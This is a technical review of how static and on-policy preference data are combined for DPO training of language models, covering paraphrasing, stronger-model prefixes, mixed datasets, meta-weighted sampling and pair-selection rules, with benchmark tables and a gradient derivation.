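Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three versions of the data. They call the sampled version "online", but they generated it only once, from the starting model, before training began.

For maths, the static chosen responses came from MetaMathQA, a dataset of questions with worked answers, and the rejected responses were incorrect samples from the policy. Sampling for the one-off set continued until the policy had produced both a correct and an incorrect answer for a quarter of the MetaMathQA problems. The static set also covered about a quarter of the problems, but it needed only an incorrect sample for each, so it could include problems the policy never solved.

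For chat, they used two sets of responses to UltraFeedback prompts, one sampled from each model and both released by Meng and colleagues. They used each model's own responses as its one-off data and the other model's responses as its static data. In both sets, PairRM had picked the best and worst of five responses to each prompt.

| Training data | GSM8K accuracy: Mistral | GSM8K accuracy: Llama-3 | Length-controlled win rate: Mistral | Length-controlled win rate: Llama-3 |
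|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | 74.4 | 17.1 | 20.9 |
| Static | 48.7 | 73.0 | 27.3 | 30.5 |
| One-off samples | 50.9 | 79.3 | 24.5 | 34.6 |
| Paraphrased static | 51.5 | 79.0 | 28.9 | 31.0 |

Paraphrasing helped most with Llama-3 on maths. Training on the static pairs slightly lowered its accuracy, while training on the paraphrased pairs raised it by 4.6 points, about as much as training on its own samples. GSM8K has roughly 1,300 test problems, so each score has a standard error of 1.1 to 1.4 points. The six-point difference between static and paraphrased data is too large to be explained by the choice of test problems. Mistral's gain of 2.7 points is less certain, and for both models the difference between paraphrased data and one-off samples is well within sampling error.

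In chat, paraphrasing the static pairs raised the length-adjusted win rate by only 1.6 points for Mistral and 0.6 for Llama-3, compared with using the pairs unchanged. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 30% has a standard error of up to 1.6 points, so neither gain is convincing. The unadjusted win rates rose by 3.1 and 2.9 points, which suggests that part of that increase came from longer answers.

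The difference between the tasks may come from the static data. In maths, the chosen and rejected responses had different authors, so conversion could remove a strong clue to the label. In chat, a single instruction-tuned model of similar size to the one being trained had written both responses in each pair, so there was probably less mismatch to correct. The original UltraFeedback responses, which have many different authors, would have been a harder test and closer to what most people download.

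Mistral scored 4.4 points higher in chat when trained on paraphrased data than on its own samples, but the same comparison without paraphrasing showed a 2.8-point gain. This supports Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that the quality of Llama-3's responses, which Mistral's static data came from, may explain Mistral's results. Llama-3's static data came from the weaker Mistral, and even after that data was paraphrased, Llama-3 scored 3.6 points lower with it than with its own samples.

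All these comparisons are based on single training runs. The researchers used the same learning rate and $\beta$ for all three versions of the data. In maths, $\beta$ was 0.3 for Mistral and 0.7 for Llama-3, and in chat it was 0.01. Sharing settings keeps the comparison simple, but the settings may suit one version better than another.

### Repeated rounds

Sampling did better than paraphrasing over two rounds. In each round of the sampled runs, Zhang and colleagues drew new responses from the current policy, labelled them and trained on them. In the paraphrased maths runs, they kept the MetaMathQA solutions, sampled new incorrect answers and had the current policy rewrite both. In the paraphrased chat run, they kept the Mistral responses and had Llama-3 rewrite them each round. The sampled chat run now used ArmoRM, a stronger reward model than PairRM, to choose the best and worst of five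 responses.

| Data and round | GSM8K: Mistral | GSM8K: Llama-3 | Chat: Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased, round 1 | 51.5 | 79.0 | 41.0 |
| Sampled, round 1 | 50.9 | 79.3 | 47.9 |
| Paraphrased, round 2 | 52.9 | 79.8 | 45.9 |
| Sampled, round 2 | 54.4 | 81.8 | 50.3 |

By the second round, sampling led in all three settings. The maths leads of 1.5 and 2.0 points are too small for either to be strong evidence alone. The chat lead is clearer, although it shrank from 6.9 points to 4.4 because the paraphrased run improved more in the second round.

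Zhang and colleagues don't explain why Llama-3's chat score after training on paraphrased Mistral responses was 31.0% in the single-round test but 41.0% after the first of the repeated rounds, apparently with the same source data. The starting score is the same in both tests, so the benchmark probably hadn't changed. ArmoRM may have relabelled the static pairs for the second test, in which case about ten points came from better labels, not paraphrasing. That would be a far larger effect than paraphrasing had in any of the single-round chat results.

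Over several rounds, sampled data have two plausible advantages over paraphrased data. New responses can contain better content as the policy improves, whereas a faithful paraphrase is limited to what the original author knew. For maths, the verifier also checks every new sample, while the paraphrases are used in training unchecked.

In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues claim that DDT matches or exceeds fully online DPO. The single-round results support a narrower claim, that DDT matches one-off sampling in maths. In chat, DDT did better than one-off sampling for one model and worse for the other, depending on which model had written the static data. The second-round results contradict the abstract's claim in all three settings. None of the experiments included online DPO in the stricter sense, where new pairs are sampled from the current policy at every step.

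### When the rewrite changes the answer

Label retention is the share of rewrites that preserve what determined the original label. For maths, this is the final answer, which a program can extract from the original and the rewrite and compare. Llama-3 kept the answer in 91% of chosen responses and 87% of rejected ones, and Mistral in 78% and 75%.

A pair is usable only if both the chosen and rejected responses are paraphrased successfully. The table gives estimates of how often that happened, assuming that failures on the two responses were independent.

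| Outcome | Llama-3 | Mistral | Effect on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers kept | 79% | 59% | The label remains valid |
| Only the rejected answer changed | 11% | 19% | The rejected response may now be correct |
| Only the chosen answer changed | 8% | 17% | Both responses are probably wrong |
| Both answers changed | 1% | 5% | The label may be reversed |

Outright reversals should be uncommon, because the chosen response would have to become wrong and the rejected one right. The bigger problem is that paraphrasing changed the answer in 22% of Mistral's chosen responses. The original answers were correct, so for these responses DPO would mostly be raising the probability of wrong solutions.

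Some of these failures may not be real, because the extraction program looks for a number after a fixed phrase and could count a correct rewrite in the wrong format as a changed answer. It also accepts rewrites with the right number but faulty reasoning. Mistral did well on GSM8K after training on its rewrites, so either the true retention was higher than measured or DPO worked despite a good deal of label noise.

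Zhang and colleagues measure retention but do not describe removing the failures before training. For maths, the same program could have removed them with almost no extra work.

### Chat labels after rewriting

A chat response seldom has a single answer to extract, so retention has to mean that the chosen rewrite is still better than the rejected one. Preserving the meaning of both responses doesn't guarantee this. Suppose an annotator preferred a three-sentence reply to a rambling one with the same information. If the policy rewrites both at its usual length, the rewrites keep the meaning but lose the difference that explained the label. Paraphrasing can also remove differences in tone, formatting and clarity. These losses weaken the second part of the assumption, that content mostly decides the reward.

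Capable models can preserve meaning well when they paraphrase. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), GPT-4.1 paraphrased UltraFeedback responses with as little overlap in wording as possible. The researchers checked 40 paraphrases by hand and found 39 valid. The exception was a response to a question with one correct answer, such as the name of a country. GPT-5 mini flagged only 9 of 400 paraphrases as possibly invalid. These results are an optimistic upper estimate of how well a 7- or 8-billion-parameter policy would paraphrase, and neither check tested whether the preference between the two responses had survived.

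Zhang and colleagues did check preferences, by measuring how often ArmoRM gave the chosen response the higher score.

| Pairs | Llama-3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 65.8% | 66.6% |
| One-off samples | 66.6% | 65.8% |
| Paraphrased static | 80.6% | 78.7% |

The labels agree with ArmoRM more often after conversion, but agreement would have stayed near 66% if rewriting had preserved the reward of each response. ArmoRM must have reversed its ranking of at least 12 to 15 pairs in every 100, so the rewriting changed something that affects the rewards it assigns.

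Zhang and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing may clarify a response and bring out its underlying quality. Perhaps it removes superficial differences that had misled ArmoRM. Or the policy may polish good responses and garble bad ones, which would widen the gap in quality and make the method more than a change of style. The paper tests neither idea. The effect of rewording on reward models' scores is uncertain enough that *reWordBench* (2025), a robustness test for reward models, includes paraphrasing among its 28 transformations.

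Scoring each response before and after conversion would help distinguish between the explanations. If the chosen scores stay level and the rejected ones fall sharply, the policy is probably damaging the rejected responses. If both stay about level on average but their order changes, a loss of misleading style is more likely. Reading some of the pairs whose order changed would also help.

Zhang and colleagues present DDT as needing no reward model. That is true of the conversion itself, but their chat labels came from PairRM. Someone who already has a labelled dataset can skip the labelling, but the experiment doesn't show how DDT works with human labels or with responses from many different models.

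### Rewriting for supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning has a similar mismatch, since it trains a model to imitate solutions that the model might never write. Its training examples have no rejected responses, so a rewrite only has to remain a good answer. Researchers working on supervised fine-tuning have developed checks that DDT lacks.

Zhao and colleagues used the model's own solution whenever one of its ten attempts was correct. If all ten failed, they sampled ten more while showing the model the reference solution, and kept a correct one at random. If those failed too, they kept the original solution.

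| Source of the final solution | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own attempt | 60% | 56% |
| Rewrite with the solution in view | 24% | 34% |
| Original solution | 16% | 10% |

Even when shown the solution, Qwen failed all ten new attempts on 40% of the problems it had previously failed ten times. For Llama, the figure was 22%. If DDT's failures were independent across attempts, three attempts would reduce Mistral's failure rate on chosen responses to about 1%. The Qwen and Llama results suggest that failures instead cluster on particular problems, where further attempts won't help much. A policy has the most to gain from static solutions to problems it can't solve, but these may also be the solutions it is most likely to paraphrase incorrectly.

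The rewritten data raised Qwen's average accuracy on five maths benchmarks from 23.2% to 30.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. With dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which gives more weight to tokens the model already assigns a high probability, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 42.0%. Llama gained 7.8 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.5 with DFT. Zhao and colleagues also tested the two replacements separately for Qwen with DFT. The model's own solutions alone added 2.2 points, the rewrites alone added 1.8, and both together added 5.4. The rewrites seem most useful as a supplement for problems the model can't solve unaided.

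Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, address the problem that rewrites depend on the original. They argue that a rewrite can be typical of the model when it sees the reference solution, yet untypical when it sees only the question. Instead of relying on a fixed instruction, they train a rewriting agent, which is the original model with a small set of added weights. Reinforcement learning adjusts the added weights while the model's own weights stay frozen. The agent writes ten candidates for each solution, and each receives the reward

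$$r=r_{\text{task}}\,\big(1+\lambda_{\text{dist}}\,r_{\text{dist}}+\lambda_{\text{div}}\,r_{\text{div}}\big)$$

The constants $\lambda_{\text{dist}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{div}}$ set how much the last two terms count.

- **Correctness, $r_{\text{task}}$.** This is 1 if a program accepts the final answer and a language-model judge accepts the reasoning. Otherwise it is 0, and so is the whole reward.
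- **Likelihood, $r_{\text{dist}}$.** The original model scores the candidate from the question alone, without the reference solution. Wang and colleagues average the loss per token, compare it with the other correct candidates and convert the result to a number between 0 and 1. A candidate whose loss is one standard deviation below the group's average gets 0.73, and one the same distance above gets 0.27.
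- **Diversity, $r_{\text{div}}$.** This rewards a correct candidate for differing in meaning from the others.

After training, the agent writes one rewrite per solution. If it fails the correctness check, the original solution stays in the dataset.

Across three models, 60–77% of the agent's rewrites passed the check for a correct answer and acceptable reasoning, compared with 53–70% of rewrites made with fixed instructions. DDT's retention figures are based only on the final answer, so they may be higher than they would be under a stricter check.

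Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference in likelihood with a problem about numbers in base 8. The original solution had a loss of 0.74 per token. A direct rewrite reduced this to 0.63, and the agent's rewrite reduced it to 0.44. The agent's version is also the longest of the three, with added phrases such as "Step 1: Understand the problem". Such predictable phrases can lower the average loss without making the difficult steps any more likely.

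An ablation with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gives better evidence that likelihood matters. The table shows average accuracy on maths and on general benchmarks excluding maths.

| Training data | Maths | General | Rewrites passing the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 45.2 | – |
| Original solutions | 21.8 | 37.3 | – |
| Fixed rewriting instruction | 19.8 | 40.3 | 66% |
| Agent trained for correctness only | 20.1 | 39.2 | 78% |
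| Agent trained for correctness and diversity | 20.7 | 39.4 | 75% |
| Full agent | 21.1 | 43.2 | 75% |

Training the agent only for correctness produced the most valid rewrites, but the model fine-tuned on them lost slightly more general ability than one fine-tuned on rewrites made with the fixed instruction. Adding the likelihood reward to those for correctness and diversity reduced the drop in general ability from 5.8 points to 2.0. Correct rewrites in a slightly different style were evidently not close enough to the model's own writing.

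The original solutions still gave the highest maths score in this table. When Wang and colleagues reproduced the method from *Mind the Gap*, it too improved maths less than the original solutions did on all three models. Zhao and colleagues had found the opposite with larger models and different training settings. Rewriting protected the model's other abilities more consistently, but DDT's experiments didn't measure those abilities.

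### Applying these checks to pairs

The two responses in a preference pair need different checks. In maths, the chosen rewrite has to keep the correct answer and sound reasoning, while the rejected rewrite has to remain wrong. A judge that accepts only valid reasoning would therefore wrongly discard the rejected rewrite. In chat, a reward model or a language-model judge can compare the two rewrites. This requires a labeller again, although it only has to confirm existing labels and could check a sample first.

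The fallback for failed rewrites also needs changing. If the chosen response's rewrite fails and the original is used instead, while the rejected response remains a paraphrase, the two responses again come from different authors. Over many such pairs, style becomes a clue to which response was preferred. It is safer to restore both originals or drop the pair. Wang and colleagues found that training only on successful rewrites lowered maths accuracy from 21.1% to 20.3% and slightly improved general ability, so dropping failures did only modest harm in their setting. If failures are mostly on hard problems, dropping them also makes the dataset easier.

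Developers can use the likelihood test without training an agent. They could sample several rewrites at a higher temperature, discard those that fail the check, and compute the policy's likelihood for each of the rest given only the prompt. Choosing a pair with similar likelihoods and lengths would reduce the risk of rewarding padding. Developers could also compare the likelihoods of a few hundred static responses, their paraphrases and the policy's own samples to see how much of the mismatch paraphrasing removes. If the paraphrases are about as likely as the originals under the policy, their main benefit is a common style within each pair.

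## Replacing part of a static dataset with the model's own text

Paraphrasing rewrites every response in a dataset. Developers can also use the policy's own text to replace only the later part of each response, the rejected response in each pair, or some of the pairs.

### Letting a stronger model write the first few words

*InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines text from a stronger model with text from the policy within each response. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the stronger model.

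1. The stronger model writes the first 2, 4 or 8 tokens of a response to a prompt.
2. The policy continues from this prefix to the end of the response, at a temperature of 0.6.
3. The reward model ArmoRM scores five responses made this way.
4. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. Training uses the ordinary DPO loss.

This method uses only the prompts from the static dataset, so it needs as much labelling as one-off sampling. A developer with good static responses could try taking the prefixes from them.

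The first few words of a response can change the rest of it. In one example, a prompt asked for a specific event and the policy declined to give one. When the response began "A few years ago", the policy described an event in detail and got a higher reward. A prefix could also lead the policy to answer a prompt it ought to refuse, and ArmoRM's score is the only safeguard against this. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that UltraFeedback, which supplied most of their prompts, doesn't cover safety.

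They expected prefixes to help because ArmoRM's score for the first 100 tokens of a response correlated at 0.81 with its score for the whole response. That figure is somewhat inflated because some responses were shorter than 100 tokens, which made their two scores identical. The average rewards of the finished responses are better evidence. For Gemma-2-9B-it, these were 0.147 for its own samples, 0.151 for Qwen's responses and 0.150 for responses with a Qwen prefix.

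The aligned weight from WPO measures how typical a response is of the policy. For Gemma, it was 0.91 for the model's own samples, 0.54 for Qwen's responses and 0.90 for responses with a prefix. The prefix seems to make responses only slightly less typical by this measure, partly because the weight averages over the whole response. If each of four prefix tokens has a log-probability 3 below normal, the weight of a 300-token response falls by only 4%. The low temperature used for the prefixed responses also raises their weight. When they were sampled at 0.8, the temperature used for the model's own samples, their weight was 0.86.

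Longer prefixes made the responses steadily less typical of the policy. Most of the gain in reward came from the first ten tokens, and the reward fell beyond 50 tokens. Win rates were highest with prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens.

A low sampling temperature keeps the continuation typical of the policy but makes the five responses more alike, so the best and worst differ less. Temperatures from 0.5 to 0.8 gave win rates between 70.6% and 72.4%, a range barely larger than the sampling error.

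The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and ordinary win rates on Arena-Hard, all with the standard DPO loss.

| Source of both responses | Llama-3-8B: AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B: Arena-Hard | Gemma-2-9B: AlpacaEval | Gemma-2-9B: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 22.6 | 21.2 | 47.9 | 41.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.9 | 35.1 | 65.8 | 54.6 |
| Policy | 48.1 | 35.2 | 68.4 | 56.8 |
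| Qwen prefix, policy continuation | 50.6 | 37.9 | 71.9 | 60.8 |

The paper's headline result is 60.8% on Arena-Hard, although the same method reached 63.7% with WPO's loss. A score near 60% on 500 prompts has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the four-point lead over Gemma's own samples isn't decisive alone. Prefixes also beat Gemma's own samples by 5.0 and 7.3 points on AlpacaEval with two other prompt sets, which is more convincing.

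Some of InCo-DPO's lead over the on-policy baseline may come from tuning. Wang and colleagues searched over learning rates and prefix lengths for InCo-DPO, but ran the baseline with settings that Meng and colleagues had recommended. When both methods use a temperature of 0.8, InCo-DPO's lead on AlpacaEval with Gemma shrinks from 3.5 points to 2.2.

### When a much stronger model's pairs are better

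Qwen's complete responses had higher rewards than either policy's own, but neither policy did better when trained on them. Llama's results were effectively tied, with differences of 1.2 and 0.1 points. Gemma did better by 2.6 and 2.2 points when trained on its own samples.

Mistral-Base, a 7-billion-parameter model with only supervised fine-tuning, gave the opposite result. Training it on pairs from Qwen2.5-72B produced a clearly higher AlpacaEval win rate than training it on its own samples. Wang and colleagues suggest that distribution mismatch matters less for a model with so little earlier post-training. Mistral-Base may also simply have had more to gain from better answers. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern with Zephyr, another model with only supervised fine-tuning.

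When the stronger model wrote the whole response, replacing Qwen with Athene-70B lowered Gemma's win rate from 65.8% to 57.2%, but the same change lowered it only from 71.9% to 70.1% when the stronger model wrote just the prefixes. Prefixes therefore seem safer when a developer doesn't know how well another model's text suits the policy.

Wang and colleagues also had Gemma rewrite Qwen's complete responses. This raised the aligned weight from 0.54 to only 0.68, compared with 0.91 for Gemma's own samples. The gap supports the earlier doubt about treating paraphrases as on-policy. With DPO, the rewrites worked about as well as Gemma's own samples. Training on the rewrites with WPO's loss gave 75.7% on AlpacaEval, the highest score in the paper.

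WPO was much less successful with Llama-3. On the prefixed responses, it scored 37.4% on AlpacaEval, compared with 50.6% for DPO. It scored 36.1% when the pool for each prompt contained four of Llama's own samples and one response from Qwen. Zhou and colleagues had reported gains from WPO with the same policy and a similar pool that used GPT-4 Turbo. Wang and colleagues suspect that WPO made Llama forget earlier training, but they don't test this. A developer should therefore compare WPO with plain DPO before relying on WPO.

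### Keeping the chosen responses and sampling the rejected ones

If the static chosen responses are good, developers can keep them and sample only the rejected responses from the current policy. They don't need a labeller as long as the static response is always better than the sampled one. As noted earlier, DPO on these pairs performs much like supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, and Pan and colleagues give a derivation that explains why.

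The derivation starts from the DPO gradient and assumes that the two responses are independent given the prompt.

1. When the margin is small, the weight of the pair is approximately linear in the implicit rewards:

$$\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)\approx\tfrac12+\tfrac14(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$$

2. The constant ½ multiplies two gradients, one that raises the chosen response and one that lowers the rejected response. The second averages to zero because the rejected response comes from the policy itself:

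$$\mathbb{E}_{y_l\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

3. The rejected response's gradient also appears multiplied by its implicit reward. That product doesn't cancel, and its average is $\beta$ times the gradient of the KL divergence from the reference model.
4. Collecting the terms gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\nabla_\theta\Big(-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)$$

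The first term in the bracket is the supervised fine-tuning loss, and the second is the usual KL penalty.

To see why step 2 works, suppose a policy gives response A a probability of 60%, each response has its own score, and each update has a step size of 1. A's score falls by 0.4 when A is the rejected sample and rises by 0.6 when another response is rejected. A is rejected 60% of the time, so the average change in its score is −0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.

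The derivation ignores the margin's effect on how strongly training raises the probability of each chosen response. This effect is of order $\beta^2$, the same as the KL term, so a small $\beta$ justifies the comparison with supervised fine-tuning better than it justifies the exact form of the penalty.

### Where the approximation fails

The linear formula is close to the true weight only when the margin is small. At a margin of 0.5, the true weight is 0.38 and the formula gives 0.375. At a margin of 2, the true weight is 0.12 but the formula gives 0, and beyond that it gives negative weights. A small $\beta$ doesn't guarantee a small margin, because long responses can reach margins of 2 or more during training even with $\beta=0.1$. Supervised fine-tuning keeps training on a response at full weight as the margin grows.

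The cancellation also requires samples from the current policy. If the rejected responses come from an earlier version, lowering their probability pushes the current policy away from that version. This happens with one-off sampling, so the cancellation is exact only at the first update.

Selecting the rejected responses also changes the result. In maths, a developer would normally keep only samples with wrong answers. The average gradient of the rejected responses' log-probabilities is then $\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\text{wrong})$, where $P_\theta(\text{wrong})$ is the total probability that the policy gives to wrong answers. DPO lowers this total as well as raising the probability of the chosen responses, while supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions does not lower it directly. Using a reward model to pick the worst of several samples similarly breaks the cancellation.

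Pan and colleagues tested the prediction using the best available response to each prompt as the chosen one, and averaged the results over three runs. On UltraFeedback, DPO with fresh rejected responses reached a length-controlled win rate of 37.6%, and continued supervised fine-tuning reached 35.8%. On the smaller Open Assistant 2 dataset, DPO reached 19.0% and fine-tuning 18.7%. DPO was ahead in nine of ten comparisons across the two datasets and five benchmarks, but never by more than 1.8 points.

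The same paper includes a more useful comparison for someone with static pairs. DPO with the same UltraFeedback chosen responses and the worst static responses as the rejected ones had a win rate of 36.5%. It also beat the version with fresh rejected responses on all four other benchmarks, including by 4.2 points on TruthfulQA and 2.9 on IFEval. Generating new rejected responses throughout training therefore helped little in this setting.

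Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a method from 2024, is the best-known use of fixed chosen responses. It treats the answers in a supervised dataset as chosen and answers from the model's previous version as rejected, then repeats this with the updated model. These labels are correct only if the dataset's answers are better. Once the model writes better answers than the dataset contains, SPIN trains it to prefer the worse ones.

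### Mixing static and new pairs

Developers can also keep most of the pairs unchanged and replace the rest. Pan and colleagues replaced 10% or 20% of their UltraFeedback pairs. According to their appendix, the starting model writes eight responses to each selected prompt, and a reward model picks the best. The reward model then compares that response with the original pair's chosen response, and the better of the two becomes the chosen response in the new pair. Each new pair contains one static response and one from the model.

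| Static chosen responses | No new pairs | 10% new | 20% new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 34.5 | 39.4 | 39.2 |
| Poor | 25.8 | 27.7 | 27.4 |

When the chosen responses were good, replacing 10% of the pairs with new ones raised the length-controlled win rate by 4.9 points, and replacing more did not increase the gain. Replacing 10% also raised accuracy on GSM8K by 1.4 points but lowered the TruthfulQA score by 1.9.

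The gain with poor chosen responses may be even smaller than it looks. The baseline had a win rate of 25.8%, and its chosen responses had a reported average score of −4.18. Another experiment with chosen responses at that score had a win rate of 26.7%. Measured against that result, the gain would be about one point. Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy data adds to the benefit of good static responses but can't make up for poor ones.

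In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) tested a much larger share. They drew half the pairs from a static dataset and half from the starting model. A reward model labelled the starting model's samples. Every run used the same number of pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

| Pairs | Tülu-3-8B-SFT: UltraFeedback | Tülu-3-8B-SFT: HelpSteer2 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: UltraFeedback | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: HelpSteer2 |
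|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 14.2 | 14.7 | 27.9 | 24.8 |
| Own samples | 15.2 | 15.3 | 27.3 | 25.1 |
| Half of each | 20.6 | 21.1 | 29.4 | 29.1 |

The mixture was best every time, though its 1.5-point lead for Llama on UltraFeedback is within sampling error. The abstract reports an average improvement of 6.03 points over using one source. That figure matches the average for Tülu alone, while the average across both models is about 4.5. The mixture also outperformed Song and colleagues' HyPO.

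Static pairs and the model's own samples may help with different tasks. On AlpacaEval, Llama scored 5.7 points higher in maths and 7.0 points higher in coding after training on its own samples than after training on static pairs. Static pairs led to better results in creative writing, by 2.9 points, and personal recommendations, by 3.3 points. Each category contains only part of the 805 prompts, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

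Li and Khashabi found that more varied text alone wasn't enough to explain the mixture's improvement. Sampling Llama's responses at temperatures of 1 to 3, or asking it for different answers, gave win rates of 21% to 27%, and the extra variety came with lower rewards. The mixture improved further when they kept only the 40% of static pairs with the highest total reward and added an equal number of the model's own pairs. Filtering by reward usually worked better than keeping the static responses that the policy was most likely to write.

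### Learning which prompts need new samples

Replacing a fixed share of the static data spends as much effort on prompts whose static pairs are already useful as on other prompts. In *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) proposed MetaAPO, which selects the individual prompts for which to sample new responses. It first trains the policy with DPO on the static pairs, then runs three rounds of sampling and training.

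1. For each static pair, compute the score $\ell=\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the DPO margin under the current policy. This is the DPO loss with its sign reversed.
2. A very small neural network, the meta-learner, turns the score into a weight $w$ between 0 and 1.
3. With probability $1-w$, sample eight new responses to the prompt, and let a reward model pick the best and worst as a new pair.
4. Train on both pairs for each sampled prompt, using the loss $w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{static}}+(1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$. Skip the other prompts in that round.
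5. Every eight training steps, adjust the meta-learner to reduce the same combined loss on recent pairs.

Suppose a static pair has a margin of −1, which gives a score of −1.31, and the meta-learner assigns it a weight of 0.3. The prompt then has a 70% chance of getting new samples. If the new pair has a margin of 0.5, its score is −0.47. This is higher than the static pair's, so the next adjustment lowers the weight for similar static pairs.

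Yang and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the potential gain from sampling. The name is questionable because a higher score means that the policy already orders the pair better and has less to correct. The meta-learner learns which source the policy fits more easily. This could still be useful if the static pairs that the policy cannot fit are often mislabelled or very unlike its own writing.

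The experiments used UltraFeedback and a reward model trained on the same data, so the runs that sampled from the model used no additional preference labels. In the table, online DPO means three rounds in which the current policy generates new pairs for every prompt.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: AlpacaEval | Llama-3.1-8B: Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B: AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
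| Before preference training | 17.3 | 18.5 | 34.1 | 48.5 |
| Static DPO | 25.2 | 28.9 | 36.8 | 49.0 |
| Online DPO | 40.0 | 38.0 | 46.6 | 53.7 |
| MetaAPO | 43.2 | 43.9 | 47.7 | 58.4 |

MetaAPO did better than online DPO while sampling responses for only 58% as many prompts. When Llama sampled responses for all the prompts, with the rest of MetaAPO unchanged, it scored 42.0% on AlpacaEval, so the extra samples brought no benefit. It scored 38.5% when half the prompts were chosen at random.

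A simple rule for choosing prompts kept much of MetaAPO's advantage. Sampling new responses for every prompt whose static pair scored below a fixed threshold reached 42.9% on AlpacaEval, almost the same as MetaAPO, and 40.7% on Arena-Hard. But that run kept the learned weights in the loss. Giving the static and new pairs equal weight instead lowered the AlpacaEval score to 37.7%, so the weighting may matter more than the method of choosing prompts.

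### Does a large on-policy share destabilise training?

Pan and colleagues stopped at 20% because they considered a larger share very likely to make training unstable and sharply reduce performance. They cite the Tülu 3 report and *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) for this, but didn't test larger shares themselves. Their results at 10% and 20% are nearly identical, so performance doesn't decline between those two shares.

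Li and Khashabi tested this more directly by varying the on-policy share while keeping the total number of pairs constant. An even split gave the highest win rate. Earlier work in reinforcement learning had led them to expect that this split would also give the most stable results, but their error bars showed no clear relationship between the on-policy share and the variation in results.

Wang and colleagues claim the opposite, that off-policy data causes instability, and cite Gemma's poor result with pairs from Athene-70B. A low score from one source of data isn't evidence of instability either. Evidence of instability would be large differences between repeated runs or a collapse during training.

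There is better evidence that relying entirely on new samples can weaken other abilities. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Llama scored 71.0 on IFEval, the instruction-following test, before preference training, 70.2 after static DPO and 63.4 after online DPO, even though online DPO sharply raised its AlpacaEval win rate. With MetaAPO, which kept some weight on the static pairs, it scored 68.2. A developer who increases the on-policy share should therefore track instruction-following separately, because it can get worse while the win rate rises.

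## Sampling new pairs once and choosing who labels them

If the static responses aren't worth keeping, the prompts often still are. One-off sampling keeps only the prompts and has the starting model answer them again:

1. Take the prompts from the static dataset.
2. Draw $N$ responses to each prompt from the starting model. Temperatures of 0.7 to 1.0 are typical, so that the responses differ.
3. Have a labeller score every response.
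4. Use a selection rule to pick a chosen and a rejected response.
5. Drop pairs whose scores are tied or nearly tied.
6. Train with the ordinary DPO loss, using the starting model as the reference.

The results depend mainly on the selection rule, the number of samples and the labeller. The old preference labels can still be used to train a reward model that labels the new responses.

### Pairing five scored responses

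Suppose a reward model gives five responses to one prompt the scores 2.4, 1.5, 0.9, 0.9 and −1.2. Four selection rules would produce these pairs:

| Rule | Possible pairs | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | 2.4 over −1.2 | 3.6 |
| Best against random | 2.4 over any of the other four | 1.9 |
| Two random draws | Any of the ten pairs, higher score chosen | 1.6 |
| Every pair with a gap above 1.73 | Each of the other four over −1.2 | 2.6 |

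A wider gap makes the label more reliable. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model's scores imply a 97% chance that the label is right when the gap is 3.6, but only 65% when it is 0.6. Two random draws also have a one-in-ten chance of picking the two responses that scored 0.9, a pair that step 5 would drop.

The last rule, from *RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024), keeps every pair for which $\sigma\big((r_i-r_j)/\tau\big)>\eta$, where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the two scores, $\tau$ is a scaling constant and $\eta$ is the threshold. With $\tau=1$ and $\eta=0.85$, the gap between the scores must exceed 1.73. One prompt can supply several pairs this way, but they may have little variety. In this example, all four pairs have the same rejected response.

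### Tests of the selection rules

Khaki and colleagues compared the rules using Llama-2-7B, which they had first fine-tuned on chat data. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt in two human-labelled datasets: Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues and WebGPT, which contains long answers to questions. For the WebGPT runs in the table, the reward model had been trained only on WebGPT's pairs. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. The win rates are from the original AlpacaEval, which compares answers with those of an older OpenAI model and doesn't adjust for length.

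| Training pairs | Anthropic: MT-Bench | Anthropic: win rate | WebGPT: MT-Bench | WebGPT: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.12 | 60.2 | 5.12 | 60.2 |
| Static | 5.26 | 65.3 | 5.14 | 65.6 |
| Best against random | 5.07 | 70.0 | 5.04 | 69.9 |
| Best against worst | 5.34 | 72.5 | 5.24 | 69.2 |
| All above the 0.85 threshold | 5.49 | 74.2 | 5.24 | 72.3 |

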